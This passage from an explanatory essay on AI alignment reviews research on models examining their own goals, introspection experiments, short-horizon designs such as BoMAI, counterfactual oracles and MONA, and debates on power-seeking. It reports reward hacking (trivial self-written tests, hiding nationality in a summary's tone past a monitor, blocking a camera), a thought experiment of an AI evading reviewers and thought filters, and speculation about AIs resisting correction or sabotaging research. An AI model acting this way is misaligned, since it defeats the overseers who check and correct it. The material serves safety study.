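The equations are also a problem. The researchers meant to use only ones that cannot be factored, but both of the examples they print can be. One is $2x^2 - 32x + 78 = 0$, which GPT-3.5-turbo correctly factored to get 13 and 3. When the researchers asked, it then recommended a different approach. Changing strategy at that point would not have shown good planning, because the model had already solved the equation.

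The second experiment used a gambling problem called the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of three levers and tries to find which pays best. The levers paid 50, 100 and 150 on average, and the researchers made the game harder by increasing the variation in individual payouts. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Depending on the trial, they told the model to choose at random, use its intuition, always take the lever with the best average so far, or follow a standard algorithm that favours levers it has tried less often.

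GPT-3.5-turbo did worst throughout, but no version of GPT-4 consistently beat the others, and none reliably settled on the best lever. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo did better when they answered immediately than when they reasoned first. In early trials, models often pulled the first lever every time because its payout looked high, so the researchers added a reminder to try all three. The data did not allow formal statistical tests. The experiment suggests that these models were poor at changing course even in a simple game, but it provides no evidence about whether a better planner would examine its values.

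The third experiment came closer to testing values by looking at how models deal with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples has a preference cycle. A trader could exploit it by charging a small fee for each swap until the person had their original fruit again. The researchers drew six cards at random from the strategy game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 which card in each pair it would rather have. When they found a cycle, they asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove it. They used 50 sets of cards and six wordings of the question, three of which asked about keeping the cycle instead.

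GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and it chose to remove them every time under all six wordings, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Ignorance of the game probably does not explain the difference, since in 400 easy comparisons between a better and a worse card, GPT-4 made no mistakes and GPT-3.5-turbo made 11.

Lucassen and colleagues conclude that preference instability increased with capability, because GPT-4 was more likely to give up an inconsistent preference. But GPT-4 also had fewer inconsistencies to give up, which by itself would make it more stable. They suggest two explanations. More advanced models may be approaching a consistent set of preferences that still lets people correct them. Or they may be moving toward resisting correction, and accept it for now only because some inconsistencies remain.

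The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also involved playing cards. In a game with a clear objective, a preference cycle is a mistake, and a model that removes it is simply playing better, but the same model might never evaluate whether it should obey its users.

### Language models that reason about their goals

The 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes Lucassen's experiments as the most relevant its author could find by that September. The author had found none that directly studied what happens when a model reasons about its own goals, and thought newer models were capable enough to make such experiments worthwhile.

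The essay imagines a future AI agent that a user has asked to evaluate a product. After sorting the reviews into real and fake ones, the agent asks itself why it did that, and answers that it wanted to know how good the product was. It asks why it wanted to know, and answers that the user requested an evaluation. Usually the agent will stop there and hand over its results. But its training has taught it to find the purpose behind each task in case it has misunderstood the task, so at some point it may ask why it does what users request.

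An agent has little reason to replace its highest goal, but it has reason to find out exactly what that goal is. A language model's goals are implicit in billions of numbers, so neither the model nor its developers can look them up. The model might conclude that its goal is to be helpful and harmless, as its developers intended, or it might decide that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe.

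Training on long tasks would partly discourage an agent from reflecting on its purpose, because an agent that stops working to do so will fail the task. But this pressure weakens as the behaviour becomes rare. Training therefore tends to suppress reflection only just enough for the situations that come up in training, and a situation that prompts it more strongly after release could bring it back. The essay's agent also has a long-term memory, so reflecting even once could have lasting effects. A limited AI whose operators clear its memory would have to reach the same conclusion again in every run.

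The author tested this by questioning Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, at length about its goals. With a lot of prompting, it could follow all of the essay's arguments and produce many of them itself. It also came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This was a single conversation full of leading questions, so it shows that the model could reason this way, but not that it would during ordinary work.

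Users have reported more dramatic changes in long conversations, where some versions of GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. The users' questions had encouraged the model to talk about itself, so it may have been playing a role the questions suggested.

### Why it is hard to forbid a thought

Developers could try to train an AI never to consider certain questions, but it might reach the same answers in another way. In one thought experiment, an AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends its instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that resembles planning a deception. It notices that longer instructions cause longer delays. The delays occur because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them, but the AI has no memory of any rejection. It calculates a small chance that its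 next set of instructions, the longest yet, will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

The AI starts to work out which instructions cause delays and how to reword them. This is too close to deceiving the reviewers, so its training stops the thought. A part of the AI that monitors its progress detects the interruption and tries a method that has worked on other problems. It represents the situation as an abstract network of points and connections and searches for a solution. The solution it finds is to send a dozen short requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way past its reviewers without having any thought that its training would have stopped as deceptive. When it translates the solution back into ordinary terms, it also discovers that there are subjects it cannot think about.

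The developers could also have blocked the abstract method, but the AI needs it to play games and route data through networks. The details of the story are convenient inventions, but the general difficulty also applies to examining values. An AI that could not consider whether to obey might still identify which constraints were slowing down its project.

One reply is that this AI wants to build the bacterium but has no comparable desire to be honest. If it wanted both, it would use its intelligence to look for honest ways to avoid the delay. That might work, but the AI would have to keep wanting to be honest as it reasoned, so the developers would be attempting reflective alignment after all.

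People could not rewire their brains, but they still invented calculators. Similarly, a system that cannot modify itself might still build tools that extend its thinking. Arbital infers that even the builders of a known-algorithm system should study reflective stability, so that they can keep the way the system thinks close to the way it would prefer to think.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment researcher, thinks the problem is more basic. He argues that a highly capable mind gains its knowledge through deep changes in itself, and that no property survives so much change unless something preserves it, including the property of not killing people. His argument applies best to an AI that makes many discoveries over a long period. An AI doing a one-hour job has less time to change deeply, but it would need to start with most of the necessary knowledge.

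Researchers could measure how well a model evades such restrictions by censoring its reasoning on a harmless task. Suppose a model must find the prime factors of 60 by repeated division, and a filter rejects the intermediate results 30 and 15. A weak model might write down a wrong number and fail, while a stronger one might write "half of sixty" and carry on. A model that succeeds this way might also evade a filter that operators rely on to stop dangerous thoughts. Operators would also need to run the filter throughout a long job to find out whether it made the AI's ordinary work worse.

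### The human counterexample

People do science, run companies and write long books, yet they are bad at examining their highest priorities at the right time. A researcher may abandon three failed experiments in a week but take ten years to notice that they dislike research. If AI systems were also good at difficult tasks but bad at examining their priorities, operators could get a lot of useful work from them with only modest monitoring.

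One reply is that people reconsider their plans when something fails, and their life plans seldom fail outright. A limited AI would have a much harder job, and frequent failure would push it to reconsider its higher-level goals. A defender of the human example first answered that failures in alignment research had made him abandon large parts of his plans but never the research itself. He then remembered that those failures had also made him question whether to continue the research.

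Developers might try to give an AI the human weakness deliberately, by training it to notice recent, low-level mistakes quickly but not mistakes in its highest aims. It would sometimes get stuck on a hopeless approach, and the operators would have to restart it. A critic objected that an AI unable to recognise its older mistakes would never be more than moderately good at solving problems. How much this matters depends on the job. An AI that spends an hour on one protein has few high-level decisions to get wrong, whereas an AI running a year of alignment research would have many.

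### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Even an AI that examined its goals might decide not to modify itself. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has reason to fear a more capable system for the same reason people do, which is that the new system might have different goals.

Suppose a company rewards an AI for making paperclips. The AI makes them by bending wire and comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable version of itself on the same reward. The new version discovers that casting paperclips from molten metal is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's standards it wastes metal. Salib cites a real experiment in which an AI learned the wrong goal in this way. Researchers rewarded it for opening chests in an environment where keys were always scarce. When they moved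 it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

Whether an AI improves itself then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and ensuring that the improved version keeps its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would therefore recognise the danger and delay improving itself. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time if AI systems had any influence over it. He adds that a few such systems might cooperate to hold back, and might even sabotage human research on more capable ones.

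Salib's argument is about why an AI might hold back from modifying itself or designing successors. It gives no reason to think that an AI will avoid examining its values, because the AI he describes holds back only after considering what its goals are and how it might lose them. A designer who removed that self-knowledge might also remove the restraint. The AI could then become able to improve itself before it understood the risk, which is one of the orders of development Salib considers more dangerous.

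The argument also doesn't rule out several routes to more capable AI. Writing a simple program to help it think poses much less risk to an AI, since the program has no goals of its own. Salib accepts that moving to faster hardware would also be relatively low-risk, and he excludes narrow AI tools that people use to build better AI. An AI that refuses to become something with different goals also has the same reason to resist its operators' attempts to correct it, which would be a serious fault in a limited AI.

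### What models know about themselves

Recent experiments have measured self-knowledge more directly than they have measured the examination of values. These experiments have to account for the fact that a language model can describe its inner life convincingly without having any access to it, because it was trained on so many people's descriptions of theirs.

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, got around this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's internal activity. He recorded the activity while the model read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a pattern that represented capitals. He added this pattern to the model's activity during another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

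When Lindsey injected a pattern into Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity, the model sometimes reported an unexpected thought connected with loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything that could have given it a clue, so it must have detected the pattern internally. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine Claude models he tested, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the pattern at the right place and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and he could not verify the other details the models gave about their experience.

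Lindsey also tested whether models use this ability when nobody asks them to introspect. He inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. The model was apparently checking what it had been about to say, a simple form of self-monitoring.

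He also asked models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and the pattern for that word appeared in their internal activity. When he told them not to think about the word, the pattern was weaker but still stronger than normal. This is slight evidence that instructions may not prevent dangerous thoughts, because naming the forbidden subject may itself prompt them.

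A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a model that always reported an injection would catch every one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a prompt that states that half the trials contain an injection and requires a yes or no answer before the model names the concept. A model that always answered yes would then be right only half the time.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected injected concepts and how often it reported injections that hadn't happened. The model normally denied any injection, and detected only 0.3 per cent of them. Yet its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms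 rose by only 0.6 per cent.

The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits. The model was still often wrong, but it was detecting more than the presence of an injection. A developer who had tested it only with ordinary questions would have concluded that it had almost no self-knowledge. A limited AI could pass the same kind of test and still have abilities that a different prompt would bring out.

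Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is also self-knowledge, but of the model's situation rather than its internal activity. It makes every test of reflection harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test might behave differently in real work. The 2025 essay on goals expresses distrust of experiments that are claimed to fool current models about their situation, and in its own experiment Claude was told openly that the scenario was hypothetical. In Lindsey's main test, the model is also told about the test. Such tests can show what a model can do when asked, but they are poor evidence of what it does unasked.

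Developers might try to prevent self-knowledge by filtering out training texts about how AI systems work, how companies train them and why people might shut them down. The model would then lack these facts about itself, but it might still be able to detect its own internal states. The Qwen result suggests another weakness, since one document in the prompt was enough to bring out an ability that the model did not normally show. An AI that could search the internet while working might find such a document. An AI that designs vaccines could avoid this by working offline from a biology library, but one that does alignment research could not.

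## Giving the system a short-term objective

Developers may not be able to stop a system from examining its goals, but they have some influence over what those goals are. The vaccine designer's objective, for example, could cover only the next hour or the next thirty years. The one-hour objective is attractive because gaining power takes time, and a system that tries to affect only the next hour might have no time left to use any power it gained.

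### Why a short horizon weakens the motive for power

Suppose an agent produces one unit per step of whatever it values. It could instead spend $c$ steps acquiring resources, such as money or computers. It would produce nothing during those steps and two units per step afterwards. If only the next $T$ steps count, the agent gets $T$ units by working and $2(T-c)$ by acquiring resources first. Acquisition pays only if

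$$2(T-c) > T, \quad \text{that is,} \quad T > 2c.$$

If acquiring resources takes 10 steps, it is worthwhile only when the horizon is longer than 20 steps. An agent with a horizon of 15 steps gets 15 units by working and only 10 by acquiring resources first. With a horizon of 30 steps, it gets 30 units by working and 40 by acquiring resources first.

Some agents have no end date but value later results less. Suppose a unit produced one step later is worth $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Producing one unit per step forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Spending the first $c$ steps acquiring resources that double output is worth $2\gamma^c/(1-\gamma)$, which is better only if $\gamma^c > 1/2$. When acquisition takes 10 steps, $\gamma$ has to be above about 0.933, so an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.95 would acquire the resources first, but one with a $\gamma$ of 0.9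 would not.

If a more capable agent can acquire the same resources in a single step, doing so is worthwhile whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, or whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. A faster system needs a shorter horizon. An AI that takes ten days to acquire extra computers has no reason to try if its objective lasts less than 20 days, but the vaccine designer's one-hour objective is too long for an AI that can do it in ten minutes. Developers would therefore have to keep shortening the horizon as their systems improved, and guess how fast each new system could gain power before seeing it try.

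The break-even horizon also depends on the size of the gain. If the resources multiply output by $k$ instead of 2, acquisition is worthwhile when $T > ck/(k-1)$. With a tenfold gain and 10 steps of acquisition, the break-even horizon falls from 20 steps to about 11. It never falls below 10, because an agent whose deadline comes before the resources arrive can't benefit from them. With a steady discount, a large enough gain always makes acquisition worthwhile, so discounting is less safe than a fixed end date. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, for example, the agent goes after the resources when they would multiply its output by more than about 2.9.

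A short horizon does not remove the incentive to seek power that is immediately useful. An agent with an hour left might still take over an idle computer or stop staff from interrupting it before the hour is up.

### The boxed myopic agent

One way to guarantee that an agent gains outside power too late to increase its reward is to have a physical event end the episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

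BoMAI chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until all the rewards for the episode are fixed. So even if BoMAI knew how to take over the world, doing so would not increase its reward for that episode.

But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and might learn this wrongly. The computer stores each reward in memory, so BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is the number in memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then look for a way to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change the memory. Past episodes could not correct this belief if nobody had tampered with the memory, because the two numbers would always have been the same.

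Cohen and his co-authors deal with this by making BoMAI favour explanations that need little memory. An explanation in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, while an explanation without such effects can track only the room and work out the rest between episodes. BoMAI gives each explanation an initial probability proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells it uses during an episode and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an explanation that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less likely, other things being equal.

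The safety proof mainly assumes that BoMAI considers the true explanation of its surroundings, and that any sufficiently accurate explanation that gives it a reason to meddle outside uses more memory than the true one. Under these assumptions, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles for good on harmless explanations approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes.

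The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times. There is little evidence for the second. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for game-playing agents, those in larger environments used more memory, which is consistent with the assumption.

The proof also gives no date for "eventually." Cohen and his co-authors argue informally that BoMAI would be safe much earlier, because it would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats both the theorem and this informal argument. But a group that wants one pivotal act might need it within the first few dozen episodes, when only the informal argument applies.

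The operator's judgment is another weak point. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a persuasive wrong answer earns as much as a right one. Cohen and his co-authors do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake, learn from it and try again. They suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its new proposal. This would work for a research plan but is less reassuring for a vaccine that a billion people receive before anyone notices the mistake, because BoMAI has no incentive to avoid harm that happens after the door opens.

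They worry more that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. They argue that the threat would hardly be credible, since BoMAI would need the operator to carry it out and the operator could simply do nothing.

### Counterfactual oracles

An oracle's forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as in the example of the bank. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it.

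A device occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The designers score the oracle only on the erased answers, by comparing each one with what later happened. If the device erases 1 per cent of answers at random, people read about 990 of every 1,000 forecasts, and the designers score the other ten or so. The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because the answers they read never count towards its score.

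*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains why such a forecast can be useful even though people do read it. Someone who asks about future dangers wants to prevent them, so a good warning should help stop what it predicts from happening. The paper also offers a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer.

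The design is safe only if the oracle is myopic. If it also valued its score on later questions, it could use the answers people read to make the world easier to predict. The erased answers must also stay hidden, and the oracle must have no influence over which ones the device erases. The staff's habits matter too, because if they respond to every erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle is forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

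Many useful questions do not fit this scheme, because someone has to be able to score the answer without using it. A weather forecast is easy to score this way, but a vaccine design is much harder, because a person or machine would have to make and test the vaccine without letting anyone learn the design.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain. For example, biologists might list 1,000 proteins and ask which would make the best basis for a vaccine. The answer contains only about ten bits, which leaves little room for manipulation. But the biologists have to write the list, so the oracle cannot suggest a protein they hadn't thought of.

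### MONA

Developers of real systems can shorten the horizon over which they train a model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want, none of which would have earned that reward alone.

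Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to spend its early actions setting up a later trick. MONA gives an action credit for its own reward, $r^I$, and for the overseer's approval, $r^A$, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. At step $i$, the two methods maximise

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

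A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but it learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. The overseer can prevent a trick without recognising it, as long as they see no particular merit in the steps that set it up.

Farquhar and his co-authors compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned reward if its tests were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the difficult cases. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that even a bad program could pass them. Its measured reward rose while its programs did poorly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times, with 649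 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

To get this result, the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this subtly changed how it learned.

In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70 per cent of the time. A model that left nationality out of the summary could therefore be right about 70 per cent of the time, while a model that hid it there could always be right.

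The ordinary model scored higher than it could have without using the applicant's nationality. It described the same finances more critically if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh, and used this difference in tone to make its decision. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality rarely flagged these descriptions. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

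The researchers also found that the monitor made little difference. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it in the tone of the summary. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, after which the camera would end the episode. It earned 1 point for each block in the hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. An agent could block the camera's view with one block, push the other into the hole and then push in the first as well. This trick earned an extra point, so it raised the total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. It is a small version of the earlier calculation, because the agent has to spend time disabling the camera before it benefits.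 Agents with long optimisation horizons learned the trick, but the MONA agent did not.

The researchers also used the grid to vary the quality of the approval. With accurate approval, a completely myopic agent did the job properly. When they added noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that worked well without leading to the trick.

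Results were inconclusive in a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes by hiding signals in their bids, but went back to competing.

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because the overseer would not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval is perfect. If the approval reflects how well a particular expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues do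 not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still notice and correct most reward hacking.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for people to judge, and ensure that no step is dangerous by itself. A step in which the vaccine designer delivers a complete viral genome might be both too large to judge and dangerous.

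### Selection across episodes

Even if training rewards one episode at a time, another process may select for effects that last longer. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes how population-based training can produce systems that change the people or data they will later encounter. In this method, developers train several copies of a model in parallel, and an outer process regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with duplicates of the best 20 per cent.

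Suppose each copy recommends news articles, and training rewards it for the clicks it gets that day. The first copy recommends good articles and gets 10 clicks per reader every day. The second recommends alarming articles on Monday and gets only 8, but its readers become anxious and give it 12 clicks a day for the rest of the week. The daily reward discourages the second copy's choice on Monday. But by Friday the second copy has 56 clicks per reader and the first has 50, so the outer process duplicates the second. The developers have selected for a strategy that gives up clicks on Monday to get more later in the week, although training never rewarded either copy for more than a day's clicks.

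Developers can have the same effect without an automatic outer process. If a company tries ten versions of a myopic assistant for a month and keeps the one that customers rely on most, it may choose a version that makes customers dependent. A group with a limited AI could reduce this risk by comparing versions only on separate tasks, where a version's earlier work cannot affect its later score.

### Approval that carries long-term plans

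MONA deliberately gives the agent some of the overseer's foresight. If the overseer has a ten-year plan for a company to dominate its market, and approves of actions that advance the plan, the agent will learn to take those actions even though it optimises only one step at a time. This is acceptable as long as the overseer understands the plan and has good reasons for it.

The greater danger is approval based on information the overseer doesn't understand. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of a model make the final decision and based approval of the summary on that copy's success. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because the fixed model picked it up and decided more accurately. Farquhar and his co-authors conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, never on how it turned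 out.

Even honest forecasts can lead an overseer to reward the wrong behaviour. In one imagined case, the overseer bases approval on a prediction market, where people bet on how well the agent will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, realise that it will lead to a high score and bet accordingly. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed. A group that relies on outside experts to judge its AI's plans could make the same mistake if it asks them only whether a plan will succeed.

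### Whether short-term training produces short-term goals

There is a good argument that ordinary language-model training does not teach a model to make the world more predictable, as a far-sighted oracle might. Gradient descent adjusts a model to predict the next word better. If a model gave a slightly worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict, training would push it away from that habit, because it would penalize the worse prediction without rewarding the later benefit.

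The argument applies to models trained to predict text and, to some extent, to reinforcement learning on short tasks. It is weaker when developers reward results that come hundreds of steps later, as they increasingly do. Even with short-term training, a simple model above some level of ability might pursue long-term goals, despite making slightly worse predictions as a result, because a general-purpose planner is easier for training to find than a purely short-term one. Harder training on short-term performance might remove the planner, but nobody knows how much would be enough.

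The second doubt is that good short-term behaviour is useful to a system with almost any long-term goal. Suppose a model's goal is to control a laboratory in five years, and the developers will retrain it if it predicts badly today. Its best plan is to predict well today. Training would then have no error to correct, and hour-long tests would not distinguish this model from one with no plans beyond the hour.

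Some critics of myopia think a capable system will acquire long-term goals almost automatically. They argue that a system able to design a vaccine has to understand how causes lead to effects, and that the same understanding applies to events years away. Nobody knows how to separate thinking about the distant future from trying to influence it. The critics expect that if developers simply searched for programs that can think about the long term, the first thousand they found would also have long-term goals.

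Defenders reply that ability and goals are different. It is easy to describe an AI that, however clever, would always take one paperclip now over a hundred in a minute. The critics accept that such an AI is possible but consider it very unnatural, and point out that nobody knows how to produce one reliably. In their view, "make the system myopic" restates the problem of removing its interest in power without making it easier.

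The critics are right that a short training horizon does not prove a short objective horizon. But their claim about the first thousand programs is a guess, since nobody has run that search, and developers do not pick programs at random. The MONA experiments are some evidence against the critics, since the agents tried the tricks during training and did not learn them. However, those agents had little to gain outside a two-step task or a small grid, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system that already has plans of its own when training starts.

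### Dividing a long problem into short ones

Someone else has to connect a myopic system's short tasks into a long project. Suppose a vaccine project would take an AI 1,000 hours, and the AI's objective never extends beyond one hour. People have to write 1,000 assignments and decide what counts as success in each. At two hours per assignment, this takes 2,000 hours, which a team of ten could finish in about five weeks. A group with a two-year lead could tolerate that delay.

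Deciding what the assignments should be is harder. Whoever divides up the work has to foresee how the pieces will fit together, and in research, later pieces often depend on unexpected results from earlier ones. For example, a vaccine component may pass its own tests but turn out to be impossible to manufacture with the others. If people give the job of dividing the work to another AI, that AI has to plan the whole project, which makes it the kind of long-term planner they were trying to avoid building.

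In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman are much more optimistic about this division of labour. They distinguish jobs with short-term goals, such as engineering, from jobs with long-term goals, such as running a company or a country. People can judge an engineer's bridge design on its merits, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

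They argue that AI will have its greatest advantage in short-term jobs. The world is chaotic, so beyond some point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a few sensible rules. Intelligence therefore has diminishing returns in long-term strategy. As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7, while heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2.

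Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the human-led firm to remain competitive, because it can use almost all of the same abilities. They expect the same of people who use short-term AI systems against a malicious AI with long-term goals. Those people could, for example, use AI to produce software with mathematical proofs of security, which would help protect important computers from both rogue AI and human criminals.

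This would make a pivotal act less necessary, since many short-term systems could provide a lasting defence without any one of them being very dangerous. *AGI ruin* does not rule out this kind of combination of weak measures.

The Swedish figures do not support such a strong conclusion. They compare people with one another, and the gap in intelligence between a mayor and a doctor is tiny compared with the possible gap between a person and a future AI. Mayors also need to be popular and well connected, so voters may pass over cleverer candidates for reasons unrelated to how much greater intelligence helps.

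The argument from chaos is better, but a strategist does not need to predict events years ahead. A chess player can win without foreseeing the whole game, by keeping good options open and responding well to each move. An AI that runs a company could revise its strategy every minute, while a human chief executive needs time to read reports and sleep. A human-led firm could keep up only by letting its AI advisers make more of the decisions, so it would gradually become more like the AI-run firm.

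Barak and Edelman also relied on evidence that is now out of date. When they wrote, the most impressive AI systems had learned by predicting text and images, and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. By 2025, developers were increasingly training language models with reinforcement learning over many steps, as Farquhar and his co-authors noted. Barak and Edelman also state that short-term systems cannot, by design, have long-term goals, which the critics of myopia deny.

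The case for non-reflective AI systems is strongest for a group that only has to finish one job. The group needs a plan good enough for that job, not one that would beat an AI-run company in an open-ended contest. People with a few months and excellent AI engineers may well be able to produce such a plan.

### Restricting long-term planners

A myopic AI does not protect anyone from a competitor's far-sighted one. In 2024, Cohen and several co-authors proposed in *Science* that governments restrict AI agents that plan over the long term. Such a rule would still allow short-term systems, including most proposed designs for a limited AI.

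Such a rule has to define "long-term", and the earlier calculation suggests that no fixed number of days would work for every AI. A one-week limit might be safe for an AI that needs a month to gain useful power but far too long for one that needs an afternoon. Inspectors could check the episode length and discount factor used in training, but they could not read a model's objective horizon from its parameters. A company might therefore comply with the rule and still produce a long-term planner by selecting among its models.

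The case for restrictions also depends on whether long-term planners tend to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown this in the form that would justify fears of catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

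Thorstad's main target is a set of theorems published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Roughly, they prove that if one state leaves more options open than another, the agent does at least as well by going to the first for most ways of assigning the rewards. An agent that has shut down has no options left, so most assignments of reward favour staying on.

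An agent that looks further ahead can be less likely to prefer shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hall that leads to two rooms and stay forever in whichever it prefers. Shutdown, the hall and each room have different rewards, assigned at random. A far-sighted agent prefers shutdown only if it has a higher reward than both rooms, which happens one time in three. An agent that looks a single step ahead compares shutdown only with the hall, so it prefers shutdown half the time. Turner and his colleagues also conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

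Thorstad objects that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without disempowering humanity. For example, an agent might keep its options open to save whales.

The threat may also be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. This "Dreamland" offers more options than the rooms do, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. If Turner's defenders reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up the option counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

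Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about the agents developers will actually build by counting possible rewards. A person can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these outcomes make a crime the best option, but that does not make a decent person likely to commit one, and training does not choose an AI's values by shuffling either.

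This last objection is a convincing criticism of the theorems, and it also applies to the calculation with $T$ and $c$, which shows when resources would be useful to an agent that values only its output. An agent with other values might leave those resources alone. But Thorstad is too confident about how well training produces those values. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. The loan experiment is a reason not to rely on such answers, because the ordinary model used applicants' nationality to reject them while writing summaries that also looked unobjectionable to the monitor.

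## Keeping runs short instead of proving long-run stability

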